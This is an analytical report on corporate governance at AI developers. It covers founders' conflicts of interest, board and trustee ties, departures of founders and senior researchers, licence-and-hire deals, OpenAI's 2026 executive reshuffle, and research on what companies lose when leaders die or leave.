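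OpenAI used some of these safeguards when its board considered a proposed energy agreement with Helion. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had disclosed their interests in Helion and did not vote. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman* reported testimony from Shivon Zilis, a director from 2020 to 2023, who was still uneasy because the proposal came "super out of left field" and was a large bet on unproven technology.

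Altman said in court that his recusal covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". That leaves out earlier stages, such as suggesting the deal, deciding how much energy OpenAI needs, and choosing which suppliers to talk to. His subordinates would also know which company he owned a third of. Recusal from the final vote can do little to address his influence on a proposal that would not have reached the board without him.

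Directors have also disagreed about whether they knew enough about Altman's financial interests. According to Business Today, some of those who voted to dismiss him in 2023 felt they could not tell how he might gain from OpenAI's deals. The board that replaced them set up an audit committee and stricter rules but did not publish the details. Infinity Compliance's *Sam Altman’s Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI’s IPO* reported that Taylor, the new board's chair, testified that Altman had been "forthright" about his other companies. Both accounts may be right if Altman disclosed more after his return.

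OpenAI's $200 million data deal with Reddit was harder to handle. Altman owned a significant stake in Reddit and took part in the negotiations, and he told the court that the board had asked him to because he had the most context. The board may have been right to ask, but a company that depends heavily on one person will often find that person too useful to exclude, which can weaken the rules meant to limit founder control.

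OpenAI's dealings with Cerebras, a chip company that Altman and Brockman had both invested in, offer some evidence against favouritism. The two companies signed a $10 billion agreement in January 2026. But in September OpenAI chose Nvidia's chips for the fastest version of one of its models, and Cerebras shares fell by 20% in a week, as 杨 reported in *Cerebras涨超10%，Altman称其是OpenAI的“密切合作伙伴”*. They then rose by as much as 9.5% in a day after Altman called Cerebras a "close partner" on social media, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Called Cerebras a 'Close Partner.' Its Stock Surged* (2026). Recusal rules do not usually cover social media posts, even though a post like this can be worth more to a supplier's shareholders than a contract.

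Six Republican state attorneys general have also asked the US securities regulator to investigate the issue, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO*. James Comer, who chairs the House committee, had supported Musk's work in government, and its inquiry began while Musk was suing OpenAI, so scepticism about the timing is reasonable. The jury that rejected Musk's lawsuit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*) was deciding whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, not whether Helion's terms were fair. A prospectus would probably contain more information than the inquiry or the lawsuit, because OpenAI would have to describe such transactions in it.

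### Brockman's financial links to Altman

In 2017 Altman gave Brockman a share of his family office, the firm that manages Altman's personal wealth. Brockman confirmed in court that the share was then worth $10 million, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses nearly $30 billion stake, financial ties to Altman* (2026). OpenAI's founders were negotiating that year over a for-profit company and who would control it. The head of Musk's family office heard about the arrangement from Altman and warned Musk by email that Brockman would have "greater allegiance to Sam". Musk forwarded the email to Brockman with two question marks.

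*Musk Weighed Offering Altman Tesla Board Seat, Jury Told* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports Zilis's testimony that around the end of 2017 Musk considered a personal offer of his own, a seat for Altman on Tesla's board. Each side of the negotiation had thought of ways to tie someone on the other side or in the middle to itself. Neither a gift between colleagues nor a seat on another company's board needed OpenAI's approval.

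When a lawyer asked Brockman whether he was loyal to Altman, he replied, "I don't know I would say it quite like that." He also has a stake in Helion and owned Cerebras shares while OpenAI was discussing buying the company. His stake in OpenAI is worth nearly $30 billion, about 3,000 times the original value of the family office share, so he now has far more to lose from damage to OpenAI than from a quarrel with Altman.

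Brockman resigned within hours of Altman's dismissal in November 2023. He might have done so out of friendship, because he believed Altman was the right leader, or for financial reasons. Outsiders can't separate these motives, which is why conflict-of-interest rules are based on a person's interests rather than their reasons for acting.

### A director who stepped down

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018, citing a conflict with his job at Tesla (Legum 2026: *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*). Zilis, who worked for Musk and advised OpenAI, stayed involved and asked him whether she should remain "close and friendly" with OpenAI's founders to keep information flowing. He said yes. Piedmont Exedra reported that she sometimes told him what was happening at the company. Documents shown at the trial indicated that he knew about OpenAI's new for-profit subsidiary and considered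 investing in it.

Altman later invited Zilis to join OpenAI's board. In 2021 she had twins with Musk, and the two agreed to keep his paternity confidential. She told Altman and Brockman in July 2022, after a news outlet warned her that it was about to publish the story. The board considered the matter and let her stay. Zilis testified that she did not discuss her OpenAI work with Musk while she was a director, but for months the other directors had been unable to judge the risk for themselves.

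Zilis left in 2023, when Musk was starting xAI and planned to recruit from OpenAI. Hinchliffe (2026), in *Shivon Zilis was caught between Elon Musk, OpenAI, and motherhood*, quotes a text she sent a friend saying "there is nothing to be done". The safeguard worked in that she did not stay to hear the plans of a company Musk was now competing with, but it worked late and depended on her decision to leave.

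Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, left the board the same year because his venture capital firm was investing in other AI companies. After three directors left, including Hoffman and Zilis, four votes were enough to dismiss Altman. Removing directors with conflicts of interest can therefore change who controls a company if nobody fills their seats.

### Anthropic's family ties and effective altruism

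Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and led Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. When it published the grant, Open Philanthropy disclosed that he was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky left the OpenAI board in 2021, after the Amodeis had left to start Anthropic, and joined Anthropic's staff in 2025.

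GiveWell and Open Philanthropy are central to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. Many of its members think advanced AI threatens humanity's survival. Several of Anthropic's first trustees came from the same network. Zach Robinson ran the American arm of Effective Ventures, which housed many of the movement's projects. Neil "Buddy" Shah had been GiveWell's managing director, and Christiano had founded a research centre on AI alignment. Of the three, only Shah, now the chair, is still a trustee.

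These links don't show that the trustees would favour the Amodeis in a dispute. Effective altruists often disagree with one another, and a trust set up to take AI risk seriously had good reason to recruit people who already did. But trustees who share the founders' assumptions are less likely to notice when those assumptions are wrong. The newer trustees made their careers in other fields, so they probably share fewer of them.

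The founders' charitable pledges, worth about $112 billion at the offer price, could create another conflict. A trustee who runs a charity, as Shah does, oversees people who could become some of that charity's largest donors. No actual conflict is known, and Anthropic could reduce the risk by barring the founders from giving to any organisation that employs a trustee.

OpenAI's critics on its 2023 board had similar connections. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley had been on the board of Effective Ventures' British charity. The directors who dismissed Altman therefore also shared ideas and acquaintances, which may be partly why they trusted one another enough to act.

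Christiano, who worked at OpenAI and served as an Anthropic trustee, now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. The Foundation called him an "independent voice" on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate, and his career supports that. It also shows that most people qualified to judge a technical safety argument have worked for, advised or lived with someone whose work they would be judging, so a rule excluding everyone with such ties would exclude most of the experts.

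### Access to presidents

A founder who knows a head of government personally can sometimes obtain decisions that the company's lobbyists could not. In August 2025 Donald Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China in return for a share of the revenue. Trump told reporters he had asked Jensen Huang for 20% and Huang had negotiated it down to 15%. In January that year, Altman had stood beside Trump at the White House to announce Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on AI data centres.

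Musk spent more than $250 million supporting Trump's 2024 campaign and then led a government cost-cutting effort. When the two men quarrelled in June 2025, Trump threatened to cancel the federal contracts of Musk's companies. SpaceX depended on some of those contracts, and its employees and other investors had no part in the quarrel.

Brockman gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political group that favours light regulation of AI. In autumn 2026 he told staff he had no plans to give it a second $25 million because it had become "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). This seems to be the dispute that Lovely called a victory for OpenAI's employees. Brockman did not need the board's permission to spend his own money, but outsiders could easily have mistaken his politics for the company's.

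Conflict-of-interest rules don't help much when an executive lobbies a president for the company, because that is part of the job. But the relationship is personal to the executive and may not pass to a successor. *‘Hard to imagine the AI industry without Jensen’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that after Huang resigned, Altman and Brockman said they had spoken to him privately, and that Altman would not comment on whether Huang should return to Nvidia.

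### What trust is good for

A friendly board may hear more from the chief executive and give better advice, because a chief executive may withhold information from directors who might use it against them. Fracassi and Tate acknowledge this argument, though their results point the other way on average. *The bright side of co‐opted boards* found that co-opted boards promote innovation, partly because managers who worry less about losing their jobs are more willing to take risks on research. An AI developer might benefit from that, but the same job security would protect a chief executive who took risks with safety.

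Founders who don't trust one another can struggle to agree and end up parting, as happened at OpenAI. In 2017 its founders spent weeks discussing how to raise money and never agreed. Musk, the largest donor, left the next year, having given about $38 million of the $1 billion he had pledged. Zilis testified that she often carried messages between Musk and the others because they were "kind of bad at speaking together sometimes". Anthropic's seven founders have stayed together for more than five years. That kind of trust lets people settle questions by talking instead of negotiating, and a founder may listen to an old friend who says the company is drifting from its purpose.

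That benefit depends on the friend being willing to speak up and having the authority to act if the founder doesn't listen. An Anthropic co-founder who disagrees with Dario Amodei has a vote in the company that holds the founders' share. Brockman could not have outvoted Altman alone in 2023 and, as far as anyone knows, did not want to.

Ties can strengthen a board if they connect directors to people below the chief executive. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Directors' Ties to Non-CEO Executives* (2019) explains that such directors may be able to check what the chief executive tells them and ask more searching questions, although a chief executive could also use these ties to gain influence over the board. OpenAI's outside directors learned most of what they knew about Altman's conduct because Sutskever confided in Toner. The directors had no comparable contact with the hundreds of employees who signed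 the letter a few weeks later.

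## When founders and senior researchers leave

Anthropic still has all seven of its founders, which is unusual. In September 2024, only three of OpenAI's 11 co-founders were still at the company (Fortune, 2024). According to press reports, all 11 people who started xAI with Elon Musk had left by the end of March 2026. Some AI developers have lost famous people and hardly slowed down. Others never recovered, though several of those were in trouble before anyone left.

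### What a company loses

Training a large model takes a lot of knowledge that nobody writes down, such as why an earlier run failed or which odd results to ignore. In 2022 Meta's researchers reported that hardware failures had made them restart the training of their OPT-175B model by hand at least 35 times in two months. Each time, somebody had to work out what had gone wrong and where to resume. A new hire can read the logs but will be slower and will repeat some old mistakes.

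Suppose that a company depends on N pieces of know-how, that k people know each one, and that a fraction q of the staff leave at random. The company then loses about

N × qᵏ

of them. If there are 50 pieces, two people know each and 30% of the staff leave, it loses between four and five. With three people for each, it loses one or two. But people who know the same things usually work together, and colleagues who work together often leave together. If both people in each pair always make the same choice, the company loses 15 pieces, as many as if only one person had known each.

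Investors can lose money too, because in a young AI company they are often backing a person. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI, raised $1 billion within months, before it had a product. Fortune calculated that this was $100 million per employee. If Sutskever had then resigned, the investors would have owned part of a company with some cash and a few very good researchers, all of whom other companies wanted to hire. Investors usually make founders earn their shares over about four years, so a founder who leaves early gives up the unearned shares, but a rich enough rival can make up the loss.

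California law makes leaving easier. Since 1872 the state has refused to enforce most contracts that stop people from working in their profession, so a researcher in San Francisco can resign and join a competitor the next day. Brookings traces the local tradition of leaving to 1957, when eight employees quit Shockley Semiconductor and founded Fairchild Semiconductor. Business Insider reported in 2025 that in Britain, Google DeepMind was using non-compete clauses of up to a year.

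Californian companies can still sue over trade secrets. 智东西's *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026) reported that Apple had sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees, accusing them of stealing secrets and poaching key staff. Such a suit works best against someone who copied files and is much less effective against a researcher who remembers what didn't work.

### Evidence from unexpected deaths

Comparing companies that lost people with companies that didn't is misleading, because people tend to leave companies with poor prospects. Economists have therefore studied departures caused by death, as Fracassi and Tate did with directors.

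In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang followed the co-authors of 112 eminent life scientists who died prematurely and unexpectedly. The co-authors' quality-adjusted publication rate fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover. According to an MIT News report on an earlier draft, which covered 8,220 co-authors, output fell more among those whose fields overlapped more with the deceased scientist's. Working in the same place or being socially close mattered less, which suggests that output fell mainly because the co-authors lost the scientist's ideas.

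People at an AI developer usually work on the same few models, so their ideas overlap a great deal, and the loss might be at or above the upper end of that range. Even so, most companies could survive an 8% loss. But the academics also kept their own laboratories and grants, whereas a start-up's staff share one budget that may depend on the person who has left.

In *Early Joiners and Startup Performance*, Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues (2023) used the same method on American start-ups. They found that losing an "early joiner", a non-founder who arrived in the company's first year, reduced employment and revenue for at least ten years, while losing someone who had joined later did only slight and temporary harm. A founder's death was more likely than an early joiner's to close the company, but the effect on the size of surviving companies was similar. An AI start-up may therefore depend on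 several early employees whom its investors have never heard of.

Most start-ups in the data are ordinary small businesses, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a laboratory with a billion dollars in the bank. Resignations also differ from deaths. A resignation could do more damage, because the person can join a competitor and then hire the rest of the team. It could also do less, because the person can explain the work to a successor first, and sometimes the company wants them to leave.

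### Splits over direction

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left in December 2020 and went on to co-found Anthropic. His co-founders included Tom Brown, the first author of the GPT-3 paper, and Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who had helped to show that models improve predictably with more data and computing power. The founders disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about safety and did not fully trust them. Amodei has since said that it is unproductive to argue with somebody else's vision and better to pursue your own with people you trust.

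Losing them did not stop OpenAI, which released ChatGPT less than two years later and GPT-4 a few months after that. Microsoft kept investing. OpenAI might have moved faster if it had kept their know-how. The larger effect of their departure was a new competitor, which raised $124 million in its first funding round in 2021 and was worth more than a trillion dollars when it listed.

The split probably also changed the mix of views among OpenAI's staff. Many of the employees most inclined to question Altman's approach had gone to Anthropic by November 2023, when the board needed support inside the company and found almost none. Leaving over a disagreement can do more good than staying and losing the argument, but it leaves fewer people to argue the same side in the next disagreement.

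Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024. They had led the Superalignment team, which OpenAI set up in 2023 to work out how people could control AI much more capable than themselves. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by that point. When he left, Leike wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products", and he soon joined Anthropic. OpenAI disbanded the team and spread its members across other groups.

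OpenAI's main project on long-term safety ended after two resignations, but the resignations seem to have resulted from an earlier decision about resources. Leike said that the team had been struggling for computing power for months, and Fortune later reported that it never received what OpenAI had promised. Investors were untroubled when Mira Murati and several senior researchers left that autumn. OpenAI's valuation reached $157 billion, up from $86 billion in February, and Palazzolo and Efrati reported that Altman had consolidated his power.

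### Departures to rivals and new companies

Musk started xAI in 2023 with 11 co-founders. The first left for OpenAI in 2024, and others went on to start companies or recover from illness. The last two reportedly left in March 2026, soon after SpaceX absorbed the company. That month Musk said xAI had not been built right the first time and that he was rebuilding it. The Financial Times reported that he had pushed some of the founders out because he was unhappy with xAI's coding tools.

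These exits are partly a result of xAI's difficulties, and it is hard to say how much they added to them. Funding continued because SpaceX paid for the computing, and Musk's votes didn't depend on his co-founders. But co-founders can usually contradict a founder more freely than people who join later, and none of Musk's co-founders are left at xAI.

Daniel Gross, the chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, left in mid-2025 for Meta, which had reportedly already tried to buy the start-up. Ilya Sutskever replaced him and told staff and investors that the company still had the computing power and team it needed. The loss seems to have been manageable because Gross was not the person investors had mainly backed. But it left Sutskever as both chief executive and scientific leader, so losing him could be much worse.

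Thinking Machines Lab has had more trouble keeping its founders. Murati resigned from OpenAI in September 2024, and Tech.co's *Former OpenAI CEO Quits in Latest Blow to ChatGPT Giant* reported that two research leaders, Bob McGrew and Barret Zoph, were leaving as well. Zoph became chief technology officer of her new company. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, also joined after about six months at Anthropic. The company raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation in 2025, before it had released anything.

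One co-founder, Andrew Tulloch, left for Meta that October. In January 2026 Murati announced that the company had parted ways with Zoph, and about an hour later OpenAI announced that it had hired him and another co-founder, Luke Metz. The two companies gave conflicting accounts of why Zoph had left. Thinking Machines had lost three co-founders in its first year, two of them to OpenAI, where they had worked before. Nvidia still invested two months after the January departures, although a chip supplier has its own reasons to invest in a customer.

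Yann LeCun's exit from Meta is the clearest case of a company's change of direction leading to a departure, rather than the reverse. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, set up Meta's AI research laboratory in 2013. He had argued for years that language models alone would not lead to human-level intelligence. In 2025, after a disappointing release of its Llama 4 models, Meta put a new group under Alexandr Wang in charge of its most ambitious AI work and cut jobs in the older laboratory. LeCun left at the end of the year to start a company, which raised about $1 billion, to build "world models", systems meant to learn how the physical world behaves.

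Meta had already stopped betting on LeCun's ideas when he left, so its products probably lost little in the short run. But Mark Zuckerberg lost a prominent senior employee who was willing to say publicly that the company's main approach was wrong, even though Zuckerberg, with 61% of the votes, had no need to listen.

### Licence-and-hire deals

In a licence-and-hire deal, a large company pays to use a start-up's technology and hires its founders, but does not buy the company. It gets most of what it wants without waiting for a merger review or taking on the start-up's debts and lawsuits. The payments below are press estimates, because the companies mostly did not publish the terms.

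| Start-up | Buyer and date | Payment | Who left | What remained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inflection | Microsoft, March 2024 | About $650 million | Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and most of about 70 staff | A small firm selling AI to businesses |
| Adept | Amazon, June 2024 | About $330 million | David Luan, other co-founders and most of the staff | About 20 people |
| Character.AI | Google, August 2024 | About $2.7 billion | Noam Shazeer, Daniel De Freitas and about 30 researchers | About 100 staff and a popular chatbot service |
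| Windsurf | Google, July 2025 | About $2.4 billion | Varun Mohan, Douglas Chen and about 40 researchers and engineers | About 250 staff, the product and its customers |

Windsurf made an AI coding tool. In spring 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy the company for about $3 billion, but the deal lapsed in July. The press blamed OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, which might have given Microsoft access to Windsurf's technology. On 11 July, the day the lapse became public, Google hired Windsurf's chief executive, Mohan, its other founder, Chen, and the best of its research team. Google bought no shares but took a non-exclusive licence to the technology, so Windsurf could still use it and license it to others.

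About half of the $2.4 billion reportedly went to Windsurf's investors, who had put in roughly $243 million and so got back about five times their money. The other half was compensation for the people Google hired, much of it for the two founders. Many of the remaining employees got nothing at first, especially those who had joined in the previous year. Windsurf kept a little over $100 million in cash.

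If OpenAI had bought every share for $3 billion in an ordinary takeover, an employee with a fully vested 0.1% would have been entitled to as much as $3 million. After the Google deal, the same stake in a company with $100 million in cash was worth about $100,000, plus a share of whatever a buyer might pay for a business that had just lost its leaders.

Jeff Wang, Windsurf's head of business, became interim chief executive that Friday and spent the weekend negotiating. On Monday, Cognition, which makes a rival coding tool, announced that it was buying what remained of Windsurf, reportedly for about $250 million. It promised every employee a share of the proceeds and waived the usual minimum period for earning shares. Three weeks later it laid off 30 of them and offered buyouts to the other 200 or so.

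Windsurf had growing revenue and a recent buyer at $3 billion, so its founders' departure probably caused much of its fall in value. Inflection and Adept might have shrunk even if their founders had stayed. Inflection had raised $1.3 billion the previous summer for a chatbot that earned very little, and Adept was reportedly struggling to raise the money it needed to compete. Their deals at least returned much of the investors' money.

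These deals also create a conflict of interest for founders, who negotiate their own pay with the buyer while deciding, as directors, whether the company should accept the buyer's offer for everyone else. If they hold most of the votes, the other shareholders can do little except sue. California's ban on non-compete agreements worsens the conflict because founders can credibly threaten to leave without a deal. The ban has an exception for people who sell their shares in a business, but in these deals the founders leave without a conventional sale.

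Character.AI shows what can happen to safety work when founders leave. Their exit left a service with known dangers to a company that had just lost the people who designed it. After the deal, the company largely stopped building its own large models and relied more on other companies', but it still ran a service on which many teenagers talked to invented characters. In October 2024 the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had died by suicide sued the company, its founders and Google. He had died in February, before the founders left, so their exit did not cause his death. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats in late 2025 and settled with several families the following January.

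Britain's competition authority decided in 2024 that hiring Inflection's team and licensing its technology amounted to a merger it could review, because a team and its know-how can be a business even if nobody buys the company. The authority then cleared the deal.

### Founders who keep control and run out of money

In March 2024, Emad Mostaque resigned as chief executive of Stability AI, the British company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. He said he still held a majority of the votes and controlled the board, and that he was leaving because concentrated power in AI was bad for everyone. Months earlier, one of the company's main investors had called on him to resign.

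Noam Wasserman says founders usually have to choose between being rich and being king. His article *The Founder's Dilemma* (2008) found that in 212 American start-ups, half of the founders were no longer chief executive by the third year, and fewer than a quarter led their companies to a stock market listing. This was because investors wanted control in return for money. In a later study of 6,130 start-ups, he found that companies were worth about 17 to 22% less for each additional kind of control the founder kept, whether control of the board or the chief executive's job. Some of that gap may exist because founders of weaker companies can't attract investors who would demand control.

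Mostaque had kept enough control of Stability AI that no one could outvote him, but this didn't help much when the company could not pay for computing. According to The Information, Stability AI lost more than $30 million in the first quarter of 2024 on revenue of less than $5 million, and owed about $100 million to suppliers.

Emad Mostaque's departure from Stability AI probably helped the company with funding. By June it had a new chief executive and new investors, and its suppliers had reportedly forgiven most of what it owed them. But its models suffered from the loss of Robin Rombach and other researchers who had created Stable Diffusion, who left days before Mostaque did. They founded Black Forest Labs, whose first image model, released that August, quickly became a leading alternative to Stability AI's.

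Wasserman's choice between money and control applies less to the most sought-after AI founders. Zuckerberg, Musk and Anthropic's founders have had both.

### OpenAI in 2026: fewer executives, and one with a bigger job

As senior staff below the chief executive have left OpenAI, its president, Greg Brockman, has taken charge of much of the company. He lost most of his management duties in 2019, when Altman became chief executive, and took several months' leave in 2024. In late 2025, Fortune (2025) described him as the company's "builder-in-chief", responsible for its data centres.

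In April 2026 Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products and business and was effectively its second-in-command, took medical leave. Bloomberg's *OpenAI COO Shifts Out of Role, AGI CEO Taking Medical Leave* (2026) reported that Brad Lightcap was moving from chief operating officer to special projects at the same time. Brockman covered product strategy during Simo's absence. He then took it over permanently and merged ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex and the service for outside developers into one organisation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI merges ChatGPT and Codex under Greg Brockman*.

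OpenAI was also closing projects, and their leaders were leaving. Bill Peebles, who ran the video generator Sora, and Kevin Weil, who ran a science group, left in April. By mid-July, 智东西 had counted at least 11 executives and project leaders who had left since April, including three people in charge of OpenAI's Stargate data centres who had joined Meta.

| Who left | Their job | When | Who has the work now |
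| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fidji Simo | Head of applications | Stepped down in July | Mostly Brockman, with parts going to the finance and strategy chiefs |
| Johannes Heidecke | Head of safety systems | July | An executive over both research and safety |
| Brad Lightcap | Special projects, previously chief operating officer | Announced in August | Brockman runs most of the commercial side |
| Denise Dresser | Chief revenue officer | Announced in August | Dali Rajic, hired from the security company Wiz |
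| Chris Malone | Head of data centres | August | At least three people, under a vice-president |

Simo stepped down because her illness, a condition that affects heart rate and blood flow, had become worse. Stanciuc (2026), in *Fidji Simo steps down from OpenAI's number two job*, reported that she would stay as a part-time adviser. OpenAI did not plan to hire a replacement, according to PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo's Departure* (2026), which relayed a CNBC report describing Brockman as the new second-in-command. Power could become more concentrated without anyone deciding that it should, because Brockman was already covering the job and knew the work, and bringing in an outsider after three months would have been disruptive.

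Axios' *OpenAI replaces revenue lead as Greg Brockman builds his presence* (2026) quoted Dresser's announcement that she had made the "difficult decision to leave". The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity* reported that Brockman had phoned to tell her that her time at the company was ending. If so, his growing authority led to her departure rather than resulting from it. He could then oversee a newcomer with fewer allies in the company.

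Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarising an article in The Verge, concluded that each wave of exits had widened Brockman's authority until he answered only to Altman. Thibault Sottiaux, who runs the company's apps, told TechCrunch that everyone ultimately reports to Brockman. OpenAI's charter mentions none of this. Brockman sits on neither board, and Altman could presumably take the work away again, as happened in 2019, but that gets harder as fewer other people know how to run it.

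Key-person risk has grown at OpenAI without any change in its formal structure. If Brockman left suddenly, the company would need new people to run products, sales and infrastructure at the same time. It handled Malone's job more carefully. TechRadar's *OpenAI data center chief leaves the company as exec exodus continues* reported that the job was divided among several people before he left.

So far the departures have not visibly hurt sales. Parekh, citing the Financial Times, reported in August that OpenAI's annualised revenue had risen 35% since the start of the quarter, to more than $40 billion, after it priced GPT-5.6 well below Anthropic's best model. Staff built that model before most of the exits, so the figure is weak evidence of what the reorganised company can do. A source told Axios (*OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, 2026) that the departures were an overdue clearing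 out of underperforming leaders. Semafor's *More OpenAI executives exit* (2026) noted that they came as OpenAI fought a perception that it had lost ground to Anthropic, which could explain both why leaders left and why the company reorganised. Brockman told CNBC that the departures were not "actually that atypical", according to Outlook Business.

Safety staff left during the same weeks. Besides Heidecke, OpenAI lost Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams; Joshua Achiam, its former head of mission alignment; and Chloé Bakalar, its only dedicated ethicist. It had not replaced Bakalar when The Next Web published *Brad Lightcap is leaving OpenAI after eight years to start something new* in August. The dates don't fit well with a link between these exits and the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI staff had dismissed the warning signs on 27 June, two weeks before the press reported Heidecke's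 departure. In September, with Saachi Jain in charge of safety systems, the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so the remaining safety staff could still help stop a launch.

The change in reporting lines may matter for longer than the departures. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, reported that one executive would now be in charge of both research and safety. That person has to get models finished and also hear the case for delaying them, and can settle the disagreement before it reaches Altman, who makes the release decision. Such disagreements were more likely to reach him when different people ran research and safety.

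## What happens when a leader leaves without warning

OpenAI had about three months to adjust to Greg Brockman doing Fidji Simo's job before she left it permanently. A company whose chief executive dies or resigns overnight has no such time to adjust. To measure the harm, economists have again relied on sudden deaths, and on hospital stays, because neither has much to do with how well a company is doing.

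### Share prices after a sudden death

When a listed company announces that an executive has died of a heart attack or in an accident, investors usually learn nothing else about the business that day. Researchers take the change in the share price, subtract the change in the overall market, and treat the remainder as investors' estimate of what the company has lost or gained.

A single death tells them little, because share prices move for many other reasons. If a company's shares typically move by 3% in a day, the average over n deaths will be off by about

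3% ÷ √n

which is 3% for one death and 0.4% for 53. Johnson, Magee and colleagues (1985) collected 53 sudden deaths of senior executives for *An Analysis of the Stock Price Reaction to Sudden Executive Deaths*. On average the price hardly changed, but it tended to fall after the death of a hired executive and to rise after the death of a founder.

The price reflects a comparison between the person who died and the likely replacement, after paying both. If a leader adds V to the company's value and costs C in pay and perks, and the successor would add V′ and cost C′, shareholders gain

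(V′ − C′) − (V − C)

A result of zero therefore doesn't mean that the leader achieved nothing. If an executive adds $50 million in value and takes all of it in pay, their death costs shareholders nothing. *What Death Can Tell* (Nguyen and Nielsen, 2014) uses this reasoning to compare investors' reactions to about 150 sudden deaths with what the executives earned. Executives who contributed more earned more, and chief executives kept about 65% of the additional value they created. On that estimate, a fall in the share price reflects only about a third of what the company has lost. The correction matters much less for someone like Jensen Huang, whose pay of roughly $50 million a year is tiny next to a company worth trillions.

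A founder's death can raise the share price because founders are hard to remove. A board usually replaces a hired chief executive who does badly, so those who die in office are mostly people the shareholders wanted to keep. A founder with a large shareholding can stay for decades after investors have lost patience, and death may be the first chance to appoint somebody else. *Good and Bad CEOs*, by Jenter, Matveyev and Roth, similarly found that share prices fell when young or recently appointed chief executives died and rose when old, long-serving ones did.

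The death of a large shareholder can also make a takeover easier. *Ownership Concentration, Corporate Control Activity, and Firm Value* (Slovin and Sushka, 1993) studied the deaths of insiders who held large stakes. Share prices rose on average, and most of the companies later became targets of bids for control.

This would vary between AI developers. Alphabet's founders lose their extra votes at death, so the surviving founder could not block a bid alone, but heirs at Meta and SpaceX could probably keep theirs. In any case, a rising share price shows only that investors prefer the next leader, perhaps because they expect that leader to release models faster.

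### Hospital stays and young companies

*Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2020) used Danish medical records to find out when the chief executives of roughly 13,000 companies were in hospital. Unlike deaths, hospital stays can happen more than once, and their effects can be studied without a share price, which most companies lack. The study could therefore compare the same company under the same chief executive in years with and without an absence.

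Profitability and investment fell when the chief executive spent longer in hospital. The effect was larger for younger chief executives, at growing companies, and in industries that depend on skilled people, conditions that apply to most AI developers. Companies did not suffer in the same way when other senior executives went into hospital. This suggests that deputies did not fully cover for the chief executive even during a short absence.

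The Danish companies were mostly small, and a large developer has more people to share the work. An illness can also distract someone for weeks before and after a hospital stay, so the estimate may include more than the effect of the days away.

The losses are much larger when a young company's founder dies. Becker and Hvide's *Do Entrepreneurs Matter?* (2013) compared Norwegian start-ups whose founders had died with similar ones whose founders were alive. Four years after the death, sales were about 60% lower, and the companies had cut about 17% of their jobs and showed little sign of recovery. Many of these founders owned most of the business and did much of the selling themselves, so the figures probably apply more to a start-up like Safe Superintelligence than to Anthropic.

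### When investors replace a founder on purpose

Replacing a founder can help a company, even though losing one usually hurts. Start-ups that replaced their founders do worse than start-ups that did not, but this comparison can mislead. Investors are more likely to replace the founder of a struggling company, and it may go on struggling whoever is in charge.

*Founder Replacement and Startup Performance* (Ewens and Marx, 2018) estimates the effect of replacing a founder by using changes to non-compete rules in fourteen American states between 1995 and 2016. Where the rules made it easier for experienced executives to change jobs, investors could find replacements more easily, for reasons unrelated to how any particular start-up was doing. Start-ups did better after the replacements that these legal changes explained, although replacing a founder was associated with worse performance overall.

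The method assumes that the new rules affected start-ups only through the supply of replacements, which is a strong assumption because the same rules also decide whether a start-up's engineers can leave for a competitor. The result also applies to companies whose venture capital investors were ready to act and just needed a candidate. But it fits the Norwegian evidence. An investor who replaces a founder chooses the moment and has a successor ready, while a company whose founder dies has neither advantage.

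### Jensen Huang's resignation from Nvidia

Nvidia designs most of the chips that other companies use to train and run AI models, and it invests in many of the start-ups that buy them. Each Nvidia share carries one vote, so Huang's small stake could not protect his job.

A scandal forced Jensen Huang out as Nvidia's CEO in less than a week, according to Inquisitr's *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia names Colette Kress interim CEO* (2026). On Saturday 7 November 2026, the Financial Times reported his relationship with a businesswoman whom US officials reportedly suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. China denied it. Huang admitted on Sunday that he had been unfaithful to his wife, and the board opened an investigation while expressing confidence in him. Late on Wednesday, reports emerged of a second relationship, with an executive who reported directly to him, and he resigned on Thursday.

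Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, agreed to run the company until the board found a permanent successor, and kept her finance job. NVIDIA also appointed Harvey Jones, a former head of the chip design software company Synopsys, as its first board chair. Until then, Huang had been both chief executive and a director.

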